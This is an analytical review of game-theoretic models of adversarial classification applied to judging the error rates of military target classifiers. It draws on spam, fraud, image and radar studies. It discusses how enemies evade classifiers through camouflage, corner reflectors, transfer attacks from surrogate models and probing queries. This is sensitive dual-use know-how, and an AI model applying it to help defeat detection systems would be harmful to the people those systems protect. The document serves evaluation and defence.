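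More general methods have weaker guarantees. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) improves the defender's choice in small steps and assumes that the attacker has a single best response to each defence. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) allows for several best responses and applies this approach to an extended spam game. The method of Benfield and colleagues also allows for several best responses, but it searches for points that meet necessary conditions for a solution, so it can return points that are not solutions. Its results also depended heavily on the starting point.

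If the program finds a mediocre classifier but works out the enemy's best response correctly, the reported error rate is accurate for that classifier, and the fielder has only missed a better one. If the program fails to find the enemy's best response, the real enemy may find a more damaging disguise than the one it calculated, and the reported error rate can be too low. For an acceptance decision, solving the enemy's problem accurately therefore matters more than finding the optimal classifier.

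Even an exact solution depends on the fielder knowing how the enemy decides. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) lists this knowledge among the standard assumptions of a Stackelberg game, along with an immediate response from the follower. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) relaxes the usual assumption that the follower is perfectly rational by using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and risks. The leader still minimises its expected loss against one specified rule of behaviour, so a fielder who adopted this model would have to estimate the enemy's psychology as well as its costs.

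## The case for averaging over uncertain enemies

A leader–follower model describes one enemy and assumes the fielder knows that enemy's costs. Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego (2020), in *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, reject that assumption for security work because each side tries to hide such information from the other. Researchers who share this view propose that the fielder list several possible enemies and give each a probability. The fielder can then report an expected error rate, or the range of error rates across the list.

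Even a rough probability can be enough to choose between options. Rios Insua and colleagues tested four ordinary spam filters on a public collection of 4,601 emails, first on the original emails and then after an attacker had changed up to two words in each spam message.

| Filter | Accuracy on untouched mail | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 68.1% |
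| Neural network | 90.5% | 76.4% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 66.3% |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the most accurate of the four classifiers on untouched mail and the least accurate under attack. If a buyer thinks this attacker will appear with probability q, the random forest's expected accuracy is 94.6 − 28.3q percent and the neural network's is 90.5 − 14.1q percent. The random forest has the highest expected accuracy of the four when q is below about 29 percent, so the buyer only has to judge whether q is above or below that figure.

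### Random thresholds

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, begin with a single enemy whose payoffs are known. The enemy chooses a behaviour v, which brings a reward R(v) even if the classifier flags it. Being flagged costs the enemy a fixed amount c:

enemy's expected payoff = R(v) − c·π(v)

Here π(v) is the probability that the classifier flags v. The fielder's loss is the enemy's gain plus a penalty for false alarms. The fielder may use any classifier, and both sides may randomize their choices.

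An invented example shows how this works. A classifier listens for the radios of enemy command posts, which can transmit for one, two or three minutes. Each minute is worth 1 to the enemy, and being flagged costs it 4. Civilian radios are equally numerous, and each false alarm costs the fielder 8. At equilibrium the two sides behave as follows:

| Length of transmission | Share of civilian radios | Share of enemy radios | Probability of a flag |
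|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| 3 minutes | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The enemy expects a payoff of 1 from a transmission of any length, since 2 − 0.25 × 4 and 3 − 0.5 × 4 both equal 1. The fielder can produce these probabilities by drawing a threshold at random. A quarter of the time it flags every transmission of two minutes or more, a quarter of the time it flags only those of three minutes, and half the time it flags nothing.

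Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the fielder never needs more than a random threshold on the enemy's reward. The payoffs depend only on the probability of flagging each behaviour. Flagging a behaviour that the enemy never uses would only cause false alarms, so the fielder has no reason to do it. If the enemy uses several behaviours, they must all give it the same payoff, or it would drop the worse ones. A behaviour with a higher reward must therefore have a higher probability of being flagged. A random threshold can produce any set of probabilities that rises with the reward, because the fielder can draw the threshold so that it falls at or below R(v), the reward of behaviour v, with probability π(v), the intended probability of flagging v. With 20 possible behaviours, this reduces the fielder's options from more than a million classifiers to 21 thresholds.

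Randomising saves the fielder money in the example. With randomising, the average cost per enemy radio is 2, which is the enemy's payoff of 1 plus a false-alarm cost of 8 × 12.5 percent = 1. The best fixed threshold flags only three-minute transmissions. An enemy that discovered it would transmit for two minutes, and the fielder's cost would be 2.8.

The enemy uses only the more rewarding behaviours, and among these it imitates the civilians. It uses two-minute and three-minute transmissions in a ratio of three to one, as civilian radios do.

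At this equilibrium the miss rate is 75 percent. The fielder's strategy keeps its expected loss at or below 2 whatever the enemy does, provided the enemy cannot learn the draw in advance, but it does not limit the miss rate. If the enemy always transmits for just one minute, the classifier misses every command post, and the fielder's loss is still 2. A fielder who reported 75 percent as the classifier's reliability would therefore be predicting the miss rate rather than giving an upper limit on it.

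The model fits attackers who gain something even when they are detected. Dritsoula and colleagues concede that it does not suit ordinary spam, since a blocked message gains the spammer nothing. It suits a malicious phone app that does harm before the app store removes it. By analogy, it suits a command post that has already sent its orders, but not a tank that the fielder destroys before it can fire. They also warn that the game would differ significantly with two or more types of strategic attacker.

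### Several types of enemy

In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) solve a Bayesian game, in which the fielder does not know which type of enemy it faces but assigns a probability p_i to each type i. Type i gains U_i(v) if the classifier misses behaviour v and loses D_i(v) if the classifier flags it. Both amounts may vary with the behaviour.

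The fielder's problem becomes one of setting a ceiling G_i on what each type can expect to gain. To keep type i at or below its ceiling, the classifier must flag v with a probability of at least

(U_i(v) − G_i) / (U_i(v) + D_i(v))

A higher probability would only add false alarms. The optimal classifier therefore calculates this fraction for every type and uses the largest, or zero if all are negative. In the radio example, the enemy gains r from a transmission of r minutes if it is missed and loses 4 − r if it is flagged. With a ceiling of 1, the formula gives (r − 1)/4, which reproduces the probabilities of 0, 25 and 50 percent.

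The fielder then chooses the ceilings that minimise

(share of targets × Σ p_i G_i) + (share of non-targets × average false-alarm cost)

Lower ceilings reduce what the enemy can gain but cause more false alarms. The fielder can find the best balance by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. With two types of enemy, the fielder has to find only two numbers, however many behaviours are possible.

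Suppose a second type of enemy, a missile unit, may be using the radios. It has the same payoffs as a command post, except that a three-minute transmission is worth 6 because it can direct a whole salvo. If the fielder gives missile units a probability of 10 percent, the optimal classifier does not change at all. It still flags only half of the three-minute transmissions. The alternative is to flag all of them:

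| Three-minute transmissions flagged | Cost against a command post | Cost against a missile unit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| All | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

The first rule has the lower average cost, but it leaves the fielder badly exposed to the missile unit. The second rule would raise the average cost by 0.2 and reduce the cost against that unit from 5 to 3.4. The averaging method recommends the second rule only when the probability of a missile unit exceeds 20 percent. Roussillon and Loiseau found a similar effect in a simulation with 101 possible attacks. When they cut the probability of one attacker type from 50 to 5 percent, that type could use more rewarding attacks, because the fielder had less reason to detect it.

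Real sensors can produce far too many different inputs for the fielder to list, so Roussillon and Loiseau solve the problem on a sample of labelled examples. They prove that the probability of missing the exact optimum falls exponentially as the sample grows. They illustrate the method with 284,807 European card transactions, replacing the real frauds with a simulated attacker who gains the full amount of any fraud that gets through. Against the same attacker, the optimal classifier flagged a €700 transaction about 90 percent of the time when blocking a genuine payment cost the bank 0.6 percent of its value, and about 10 percent of the time when it cost 7.4 percent. The change in the bank's own costs therefore raised the miss rate for a €700 fraud from about 10 to about 90 percent.

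The fielder can also adjust the ceilings during repeated play. After a target of type i appears, it lowers G_i. After a non-target that the classifier might have flagged, it raises the ceiling responsible. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the total extra loss, compared with the best fixed rule, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average extra loss per round shrinks towards zero. But the fielder must learn the truth about every object afterwards, including the targets it missed, which few armies could do. It must also know each type's gains and losses from the start, because play teaches it only how often each type appears.

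A fielder who can observe the same object many times may mainly need to know which disguise is easiest for the enemy. Yasodharan and Loiseau, in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, study an attacker who chooses among patterns of behaviour, some harder to adopt than others, and a classifier that decides after n independent readings. They prove that equilibrium errors shrink exponentially as n grows, at the same rate as in an ordinary test against the attacker's easiest pattern. The result requires every pattern open to the attacker to resemble the easiest one more than it resembles normal behaviour, and good camouflage would violate that condition. It also requires independent readings, and successive radar images of a tank under the same net are not independent.

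### Simulating the enemy's decision

The Bayesian game still assumes that the enemy knows the fielder's payoffs and probabilities. Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption. The analyst advises only one side and treats the other side's decision as an uncertain event to forecast. *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to the problem that Dalvi and colleagues posed in 2004.

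The fielder first trains an ordinary classifier on undisguised examples to estimate how often each appearance x occurs among targets and among non-targets. It then assigns a probability distribution to each thing it does not know about the enemy, including the gain from a miss, the loss from detection, the cost of each change and the enemy's appetite for risk.

The enemy's estimate of its chance of detection is harder to model because it depends on what the enemy thinks the fielder believes, which depends on what the fielder thinks the enemy believes, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop after one step, by centring the distribution for this estimate on the fielder's own probability that the object is a target.

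Next, a program draws one value from every distribution, which produces one fully specified enemy, and finds that enemy's best disguise for a target that looks like x. It repeats this 1,000 times. If 700 of the simulated enemies make x look like z, the program sets the attack probability P(x → z) at 0.7. When the sensor records z, the classifier adds up all the ways in which a target could have come to look like that:

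P′(z | target) = Σ P(x → z) · P(x | target)

The rest of the calculation follows Dalvi and colleagues, except that in their formula every attack probability is 0 or 1, which is why their classifier could miss a tank in the open. If a fifth of the simulated enemies leave the tank undisguised, its normal appearance keeps a fifth of its original weight as evidence of a target.

Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on the same 4,601 emails, with an attacker who could add one word to each spam message. Across 100 random divisions of the data, with both kinds of error counting equally, naive Bayes was 76.1 percent accurate under attack and the new method was 91.9 percent accurate. The share of spam missed fell from 50.0 to 17.7 percent. The new method's false-alarm rate was 1.9 percent. The published rate for naive Bayes, 68.0 percent, is incompatible with its accuracy and is probably a misprint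 for 6.8 percent.

This test favoured the classifier, because the simulated attacker's payoffs were the means of the distributions that the classifier assumed. Those distributions were also narrow. The one for the gain from a missed message had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of only 0.1.

In a second, harder test, Naveiro and colleagues made the attacker's estimate of its chance of detection differ from the one the classifier assumed. The new method's accuracy stayed above 87 percent, and it was more robust than a game-theoretic version that treated the estimate as known. When the attacker behaved as expected, the two performed about equally, and assuming too much uncertainty reduced accuracy. The test did not vary the attacker's gains and costs, or include attacker changes that the classifier did not account for.

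The weakness against undisguised targets may also remain, because adding a word took so little effort that the simulated attackers almost never left spam untouched. Naveiro and colleagues report the method's error rates only for mail under attack, so the results do not show how much untouched spam it would miss.

### An average or a range

The radar and heat classifiers from the earlier example show what a fielder might report. Suppose the fielder thinks there is an 80 percent chance of facing the hurried enemy from the convoy example and a 20 percent chance of facing a patient one. The hurried enemy counts using nets as a loss of 45 points, while the patient one does not mind the delay. Either enemy sees which classifier the fielder has bought before it chooses a disguise.

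| | Miss rate, hurried enemy | Miss rate, patient enemy | Expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar classifier | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Heat classifier | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The radar classifier has the lower expected miss rate, but to find this the fielder must average the results across enemies rather than average the enemies themselves. An enemy with the average dislike of delay would subtract 36 points from the value of nets. Against the radar classifier, nets would then be worth 50 − 36 = 14 to it and blankets 10, so it would use nets and the miss rate would be 50 percent. A fielder who planned for that average enemy would buy the heat classifier. Adversarial risk analysis avoids this mistake by working out each simulated enemy's decision before averaging.

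Whether 18 percent is a useful figure depends on what the probabilities describe. If a fifth of the enemy's units are patient and the rest are hurried, the radar classifier will miss about 18 percent of vehicles over a long war. But if the probabilities describe uncertainty about a single army, the miss rate will be either 10 or 50 percent, and reporting only the average would hide a one-in-five chance of missing half the vehicles. A force that can survive missing at most 45 percent of vehicles should choose the heat classifier, even though its expected miss rate is more than twice as high.

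Critics can fairly ask where the 20 percent came from. An email provider can count the kinds of spam among millions of messages, but an army fights few wars, against enemies that differ, so it has far less data for estimating such probabilities. If the 20 percent is a guess, a precise calculation based on it can make it look like a measurement.

Supporters reply that the other methods also rely on assumptions about the enemy, and leave less room for doubt about them. A leader–follower model with one set of costs in effect assigns a probability of 100 percent to an enemy with those costs. A worst-case analysis treats the most damaging permitted enemy as certain to appear. The weighted average from representative tests also depends on the share assigned to each disguise. The reply is sound, but it does not show that any particular probability is correct.

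The fielder can rely less on exact probabilities by reporting the probability at which its decision would change. Here the radar classifier has the lower expected miss rate unless the probability of facing the patient enemy exceeds 75 percent. An analyst who put that probability at 10 percent would report an expected miss rate of 14 percent for the radar classifier, and one who put it at 60 percent would report 34 percent. Both would still choose the radar classifier, so averaging is more useful for choosing a classifier than for stating its error rate.

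A range of 10 to 50 percent shows the uncertainty about one army better than an average of 18 percent, but it covers only the enemies on the list. An enemy whose cover defeats both sensors would be left out of the range and would have a probability of zero in the average. The fielder can add such an enemy to the list. If the fielder adds every enemy it cannot rule out, the top of the range becomes the worst-case figure.

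## How much the enemy knows about the fielded model

Game models represent what the enemy knows about the classifier through the order of moves. In a leader–follower game, the enemy sees the entire finished classifier before acting, while in a simultaneous game it acts without seeing any of it. Most real enemies fall between the two. An army might know from a sales brochure that a missile carries a radar seeker, or it might recover a damaged missile but be unable to read its software.

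Brückner and colleagues describe the assumption that the enemy can fully see the fielded model as "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality", because email providers and credit card companies do not publish full accounts of their security measures. Armies have even more reason to keep theirs secret. Their simultaneous game still assumes that each side knows the other's options and what it stands to lose from each outcome, but not which option it will choose. An enemy that had never heard of the heat classifier in the earlier example would know less than that.

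### A wrong guess about the threshold

In the worked example with two bell curves, a fielder who expects an enemy with a reach of 1 commits to a threshold of 0.5. If the enemy knows the threshold, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 30.9 percent.

Suppose instead that the enemy believes the threshold is 1. As before, it lowers every target score between 1 and 2 to just under 1. The altered targets still score above 0.5, so the classifier flags them. The miss rate is 6.7 percent, the false-alarm rate is still 30.9 percent, and the average is 18.8 percent, all the same as if the enemy had disguised nothing.

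Other mistakes help the fielder less. The true threshold in this table is always 0.5:

| Threshold the enemy believes in | Miss rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 0.6 | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.4 | 27.4% | 29.1% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 23.4% |

A sensible enemy would guess low when estimating the classifier's threshold, because a guess even slightly too high makes every disguise useless, while one slightly too low only leaves a few targets that it can't disguise well enough. If it knew only that the threshold was around 0.5, it could aim for 0.4, and the miss rate would fall by less than four percentage points.

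An enemy doesn't need to be certain of the threshold either. Suppose it considers only two thresholds possible, 0.5 and 1. Once it thinks 0.5 is more likely, its best plan is to hide every target it can from the lower threshold. The miss rate is then 30.9 percent, the same as with full knowledge.

These results also assume that each unit of change uses some of the enemy's resources. If changes of up to one unit used none, the enemy could lower every target's score by the full unit without knowing the threshold, and the miss rate would again be 30.9 percent. Keeping the threshold secret therefore helps only when the enemy has a reason to limit its disguise.

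### A secret choice between two networks

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) uses measured error rates to estimate the value of keeping secret whether the fielder's network is "defended", meaning that its makers have tried to make it resist altered images. The work concerns ordinary photographs, not weapons.

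The enemy in their study cannot inspect or query the fielder's network. It works out small changes that fool a surrogate, a stand-in network of its own, and hopes the same changes will fool the fielder's network. If they do, the attack is said to transfer. The enemy has to decide whether its surrogate should be a defended or an undefended network.

Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attack programs on 181 networks, using 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. The networks classified either CIFAR-10 images or ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate matched the target, defended against defended or undefended against undefended. The table shows the error rates on ImageNet under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM:

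| Enemy's surrogate | Fielder uses an undefended network | Fielder uses a defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

These are total error rates. Without an attack, the undefended networks misclassify 24.2 percent of the photographs and the defended ones 28.3 percent.

The table has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so a fielder who can keep its choice secret should randomise. Let q be the probability that it uses an undefended network. The enemy does equally well with either surrogate when

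58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.215, and the error rate is 36.07 percent whichever surrogate the enemy uses. If the fielder has to announce one choice, it should announce a defended network. The enemy will match it, and the error rate will be 36.41 percent.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security. Announcing the choice of network raised the error rate by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection. But in their game the fielder, who moves first, can announce only a pure strategy, meaning one definite network, and the extra errors come from that restriction. A fielder who instead announced the lottery over networks, with its 21.5 percent chance of an undefended one, would still have an error rate of 36.07 percent, because in a zero-sum game the player who moves first loses nothing by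 disclosing its best mixture. The fielder has to hide only the result of the draw, as it does with the random thresholds of Dritsoula and colleagues.

The difference here is 0.34 points, far less than the 10 points between a secret lottery and an announced choice in the example with radar and heat classifiers. Those two classifiers had opposite weaknesses, so switching between them left the enemy with no good disguise. In the ImageNet table, the undefended network is only slightly better against one surrogate and far worse against the other. With the same attack on CIFAR-10, the defended networks have the lower error rate against both surrogates. In that case, the fielder should always use a defended network and gains nothing by hiding that choice.

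A lottery is also risky if the draw leaks. An enemy that learned the result would cause an error rate of 58.16 percent when the draw produced an undefended network and 36.41 percent otherwise, an average of 41.1 percent. The fielder would risk adding about five percentage points of error to remove a third of a point, which makes sense only if the chance of a leak is below about 7 percent.

A military could run such a lottery by loading different networks into missiles of the same type. An enemy that captured one missile would not learn which network was in the next. But it would have an actual copy of one network, and the table covers only enemies that work from surrogates.

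### Tests with the wrong surrogate

How far a military can trust published test results also depends on how closely the surrogate used in the tests matches the target. According to Fenaux and colleagues, earlier benchmarks of transfer attacks used only undefended surrogates, even when the target was defended. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended surrogate raised the error rate of defended networks by 4.6 percentage points, while the best attack from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2 points, 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, where they compared the two games at equilibrium, the ratio was 2.15.

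Fenaux and colleagues used ten defended networks of increasing robustness as surrogates and found no clear link between a surrogate's robustness and the success of the attacks made with it. An enemy that knows only that the fielded network is defended can therefore download any of several public defended networks and do much better than the older benchmarks suggest. A tester who used undefended surrogates to represent an uninformed enemy would overestimate how much protection secrecy provides, because some of the apparent protection would come from the poor choice of surrogate.

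### From a full copy to no inside information

A military that fields a classifier has more to hide than whether the network is defended. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report on military AI, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured the damage an enemy could do at five levels of knowledge. They used CIFAR-10 rather than military images. They trained a simple network that classified 73 percent of unaltered images correctly, then attacked it with a standard method that changes each pixel slightly. An enemy without a copy of the network trained a surrogate on whatever it had.

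| What the enemy has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The network, with all its parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An enemy with full knowledge of the network lowered its accuracy by 65 percentage points. An enemy with neither the training data nor the architecture still lowered it by 55 points, to 18 percent, when guessing among the ten classes would give 10 percent. Zhang and colleagues repeated the second attack after heavily blurring the enemy's own training images, as if they came from a different sensor, and the network's accuracy rose only to 20 percent.

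Hiding the architecture from an enemy that had the training data raised the classifier's accuracy by 6 points, and hiding the data from an enemy that knew the architecture raised it by 5. Hiding both raised accuracy by only 2 or 3 points more than hiding one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ways to recover from a leak. A fielder can split its training data into parts, train a separate network on each, field one and keep the others in reserve. If the enemy steals the fielded network, the fielder replaces it with another, and the enemy's full knowledge of the first becomes useless. But each network learns from less data and is easier to fool. With three networks, accuracy under the attack without inside information was 10 to 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for one network trained on all the data.

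On these figures, shelving gives higher expected accuracy than a single network only if the probability of theft exceeds 70 percent. The single network's expected accuracy is 18 percent minus 10 points times that probability, which at 70 percent equals the 11 percent expected with shelving. The researchers likewise recommend shelving only when a full-knowledge attack is highly likely. Scrambling the pixels before classification was more effective against attacks, whatever the enemy knew, but made the network about 20 percent less accurate.

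They warn that results may vary from case to case and recommend that the Department of Defense repeat such tests on its production models. They still advise the department to protect its training data and model details, mainly because an enemy without them has to spend more to build a good surrogate.

### Radar images of military vehicles

The closest later test on military images suggests that secrecy can be worth more for such images. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), by Peng, Peng and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology, used a public collection from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The collection pairs 1,345 real radar images of ten types of military vehicle with computer-simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles.

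They trained eleven networks on the real images. The enemy trained its surrogate on either those images or only the simulated ones. In the second case it also computed its pixel changes on simulated images, and the researchers then applied them to the real ones. The target networks made almost no errors on unaltered images, so the success rates below are close to error rates. The first rate is for one network, and the others are averages over several.

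| What the enemy has | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A copy of the network | 99.6% |
| The real training images, but not the network | 51.9% |
| Simulated images only | 25.0% |
| Simulated images and an improved surrogate | 47.4% |

The table shows results for a basic attack. The highest average success rate among six attacks was 79.5 percent with the real images and 42.5 percent with simulated images alone.

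The last row shows how quickly such protection can shrink. Peng and colleagues retrained the surrogate so that the most damaging change to a simulated image would be close to the most damaging change to a noisy copy of it. They then adjusted the surrogate's structure with the same aim. Together, these two steps recovered most of the advantage that the real images had given, without using any real radar images or contact with the target networks. A test with the original surrogate would have overstated the value of keeping the images secret.

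An enemy with poor recognition software may still be able to build good attacks. One surrogate, trained on simulated images, recognised only 46 percent of the real vehicles, compared with 66 percent for another. Before any improvement, the less accurate surrogate still had the higher average attack success rate, at 39 percent compared with 25 percent.

The experiment helped its simulated enemy by giving it a matching image for every viewing angle and letting it change pixels directly instead of altering a vehicle. But it also hindered the enemy by limiting it to simulation when building a surrogate. A real enemy owns the vehicles it wants to hide and could photograph them with its own radar, which might produce a better surrogate. The researchers also attacked the same images that the target networks had trained on, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on new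 images.

A classifier can be harder to fool when the enemy does not know the angle from which it will view a vehicle. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated metal corner reflectors, which return a strong radar echo, placed on and around military vehicles. They measured the share of a network's correct identifications that became errors once the reflectors were in place. An enemy that knew the network and the exact viewing angle could reach up to 99.2 percent with one reflector. Without knowing the angle, it needed four reflectors facing different directions and reached 69.1 percent. Four reflectors in random positions reached only 7.4 percent, so most of the effect came from using the network to choose the positions.

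Positions that the enemy chose on a surrogate instead usually lost much of their effect on a different network. The positions from one surrogate, however, produced a rate of 76.9 percent on another network, higher than the 69.1 percent on the surrogate itself. Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack with a real radar in flight.

Other recent work also finds that attacks transfer. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), a study of radars that adapt to their surroundings, reports attack success rates of 76.9 and 71.2 percent against unfamiliar classifiers. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that camouflage designed against one detector of civilian vehicles lowered the detection score of unfamiliar detectors by at least 47 percent. Most of this evidence comes from altered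 or simulated images, and printed patterns were much harder to use in RAND's own field trials.

### Learning the classifier by trial

An enemy can also learn about a classifier by presenting it with objects and watching how it responds. In 2005 Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who starts with one object that a linear classifier flags and one that it passes, and can then test any other object. The attacker looks for a disguise that takes little more effort than the easiest one that works, without trying to reconstruct the whole classifier.

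If the features can take any value and the effort of changing each one rises steadily, the easiest disguise changes only the feature with the most influence per unit of effort. The attacker finds it by varying one feature at a time until the classifier's answer changes. Lowd and Meek prove that this method gets as close to the minimum effort as the attacker likes, with a manageable number of queries. For yes-or-no features, the attacker starts from an object that passes, then undoes unnecessary changes and replaces two changes with one until neither step is possible. The resulting disguise takes less than twice the minimum effort. Lowd and Meek tested the method on spam filters with more than 250,000 features and found it practical, even when the attacker used only a list of 1,000 common English words.

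The worked example has a single score, so finding the threshold is even easier. If the enemy knows that the threshold lies between 0 and 2 and can set an object's score exactly, each trial can halve the remaining range, so ten trials would locate the threshold to within 0.002.

Whether an enemy can run those trials depends on the weapon. Fenaux and colleagues consider query attacks easy to limit, because the operator of an online service can restrict the number of requests. An enemy can run few trials against a missile in the field, and it may lose a vehicle in each one. The results are also hard to interpret, since a missile may miss for reasons unrelated to its classifier. If the enemy captured a working copy, however, it could run as many trials as it liked without reading the software. It would then know almost as much as the fully informed follower in the leader–follower model.

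### Whether an acceptance figure may count on secrecy

Suppose a military will accept a classifier only if its average error is at most 20 percent. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier in the worked example passes if the enemy believes the threshold is 1, but fails with an average error of 30.9 percent if the enemy knows the real threshold. People who favor relying on secrecy can argue that rejecting the classifier would be a mistake, because the enemy may never be fully informed. Rejection would leave soldiers without a useful classifier, or with an older one.

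The 18.8 percent figure depends as much on the enemy's beliefs as on the classifier. The fielder cannot observe those beliefs, and an enemy that has stolen a copy of the model has good reason to hide the theft. The fielder could therefore report a low error rate for years after it stopped being true.

Counting on secrecy can also change which classifier the fielder builds. If the enemy believes the threshold is 1, the fielder does better with 0.99 than with 0.5:

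| Fielder's threshold | Average error if the enemy believes in 1 | Average error if the enemy knows the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 15.9% | 32.9% |
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 30.9% |

The threshold of 0.99 has the lower expected error if the fielder is more than about 41 percent sure that the enemy is mistaken. But its miss rate is 49.6 percent if the enemy knows the threshold, so a force that could not survive missing half the targets should still choose 0.5.

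Secrets that change with each mission are safer to count on than those the enemy can learn once and keep. Once the enemy has a network's parameters or training images, the fielder cannot take them back, and replacing the network takes time. A random draw or an aircraft's direction of approach is new on each mission, so a leak on one mission does not compromise the next. The acceptance figure could reasonably allow for such secrets, provided that the fielder really does renew them. A satellite's direction of view would not qualify, because its orbit is predictable. It is safer to calculate the figure as if the enemy already knows everything it could learn once and keep.

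That caution would be excessive if secrecy reliably made a large difference, but the experiments gave conflicting results. In the RAND test, hiding everything about the network prevented 10 of a possible 65 points of accuracy loss. In the radar test, doing so cut a basic attack's success rate from nearly 100 percent to 25 percent, but a better surrogate model raised it to 47 percent.

Better evidence would come from repeating RAND's comparison on a fielded classifier with real military images. One team would attack the classifier with a full copy. Another would have only public information, a third the training images, and a fourth a sealed captured weapon that it could test but not open. Each team would need enough time to improve its surrogates, including defended ones, and would have to disguise real vehicles. If the team with only public information did nearly as much damage as the team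 with the copy, secrecy would add too little protection to count. If a large gap remained, the fielder would still need to know how long such secrets last. Records of captured equipment and stolen data could help answer that.

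## What evasion costs the enemy and what the enemy wants

An enemy with a full copy of the classifier can work out which disguise would defeat it. But the enemy still needs resources to make that disguise, and it may want something other than to hide its targets. The game models include a cost function for the disguise and a goal for the enemy, and a mistake in either can make the predicted error rate wrong.

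### Three forms of cost

Dalvi and colleagues assign a penalty to each feature the enemy changes. Brückner and Scheffer base the penalty on the squared distance between the original object and the altered one, so each further step adds more than the last. Adversarial training sets a hard limit on how far the enemy can alter the object, with no penalty for changes within that limit.

The difference shows when the stakes change. In the worked example, hiding a target is worth B to the enemy, and its reach is 1. The example has only one score, so the price per feature becomes a price per unit of change. Suppose the targets become more important and B doubles:

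| Form of cost | Cost of lowering a score by d | Reach | Reach after B doubles | Lowest average error after B doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | c·d | B/c | 2 | 50.0% |
| Squared distance | (ρ/2)·d² | √(2B/ρ) | 1.41 | 38.5% |
| Hard limit | 0 up to the limit | the limit | 1 | 30.9% |

Before the change, all three forms gave a reach of 1 and an error of 30.9 percent, so observing the enemy's reach in one period would not show which form to use for the next.

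Battlefield costs fit none of the three closely. An army buys camouflage nets in bulk, before it knows how each vehicle will score. Suppose a net can lower any vehicle's score by up to 1, and the threshold is 0.5. The classifier misses 6.7 percent of vehicles without nets and 30.9 percent with them. A net changes the outcome for 24 percent of vehicles, so it is worth buying only if it costs less than 24 percent of B. The worked example favors the enemy more, because there the enemy pays only for disguises that succeed.

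Buying in advance also gives the fielder a chance to deter the enemy. Suppose a net costs 30 percent of B. At a threshold of 1, nets would save 34 percent of vehicles, so the enemy buys them and the average error is 32.9 percent. At a threshold of 0.75, they would save just under 30 percent, so the enemy buys none and the average error is 16.6 percent. But if the true price is 29 percent of B, the enemy buys nets at 0.75 too, and overestimating the price by one percentage point of B almost doubles the average error, to 31.4 percent.

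Losses of mobility can overlap. A crew that has already stopped to put up a net loses little extra time by adding a heat blanket, but a fixed penalty per feature would count both delays in full. The loss also depends on the operation, since a dug-in unit loses almost nothing by staying under a net, while an advancing one may arrive too late to fight. If the same army has a reach of 1.5 in defence and 0.5 in attack, the lowest average error is 40.1 percent when it defends and 22.7 percent when it attacks.

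A disguise can also be conspicuous, which lowers its benefit rather than raising its price. *VFACamou* (2026), a study of clothing that hides soldiers from the detectors on drones, points out that people easily notice existing patterns of this kind. If a human analyst spots a quarter of the disguised targets that the classifier passes, getting past the classifier is worth only three-quarters as much. With a price per unit, the reach then falls from 1 to 0.75 and the lowest average error from 30.9 to 26.6 percent, even before counting the targets that the analyst finds.

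### A limit that keeps the disguise useful

The similarity limit that Benfield and colleagues proposed in October 2025 is a hard limit meant to exclude disguises that defeat their own purpose. Their simulated enemy may alter an item only as long as

similarity(x′, x) ≥ δ

where x is the original, x′ is the altered version and δ is a threshold that the fielder sets. For text they use cosine similarity. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, which defines a direction in space, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

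Their reworded scam email had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, and the string of meaningless letters had 0.735, so a limit of 0.9 allows the rewording but not the nonsense. If there were a penalty on distance instead, the enemy might still choose the nonsense when the gain was large enough. The hard limit also lets the fielder use cosine similarity. The solution method for Brückner and Scheffer's game cannot handle that measure because it needs a single best disguise for each classifier.

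Cosine similarity would be a poor choice for radar, because it ignores overall scale. A coating that halved the brightness of every pixel would leave the similarity at 1, so the model would treat the coated tank as unaltered. A military would need to measure how the disguise affects the vehicle's usefulness, and image similarity may be a poor guide to that.

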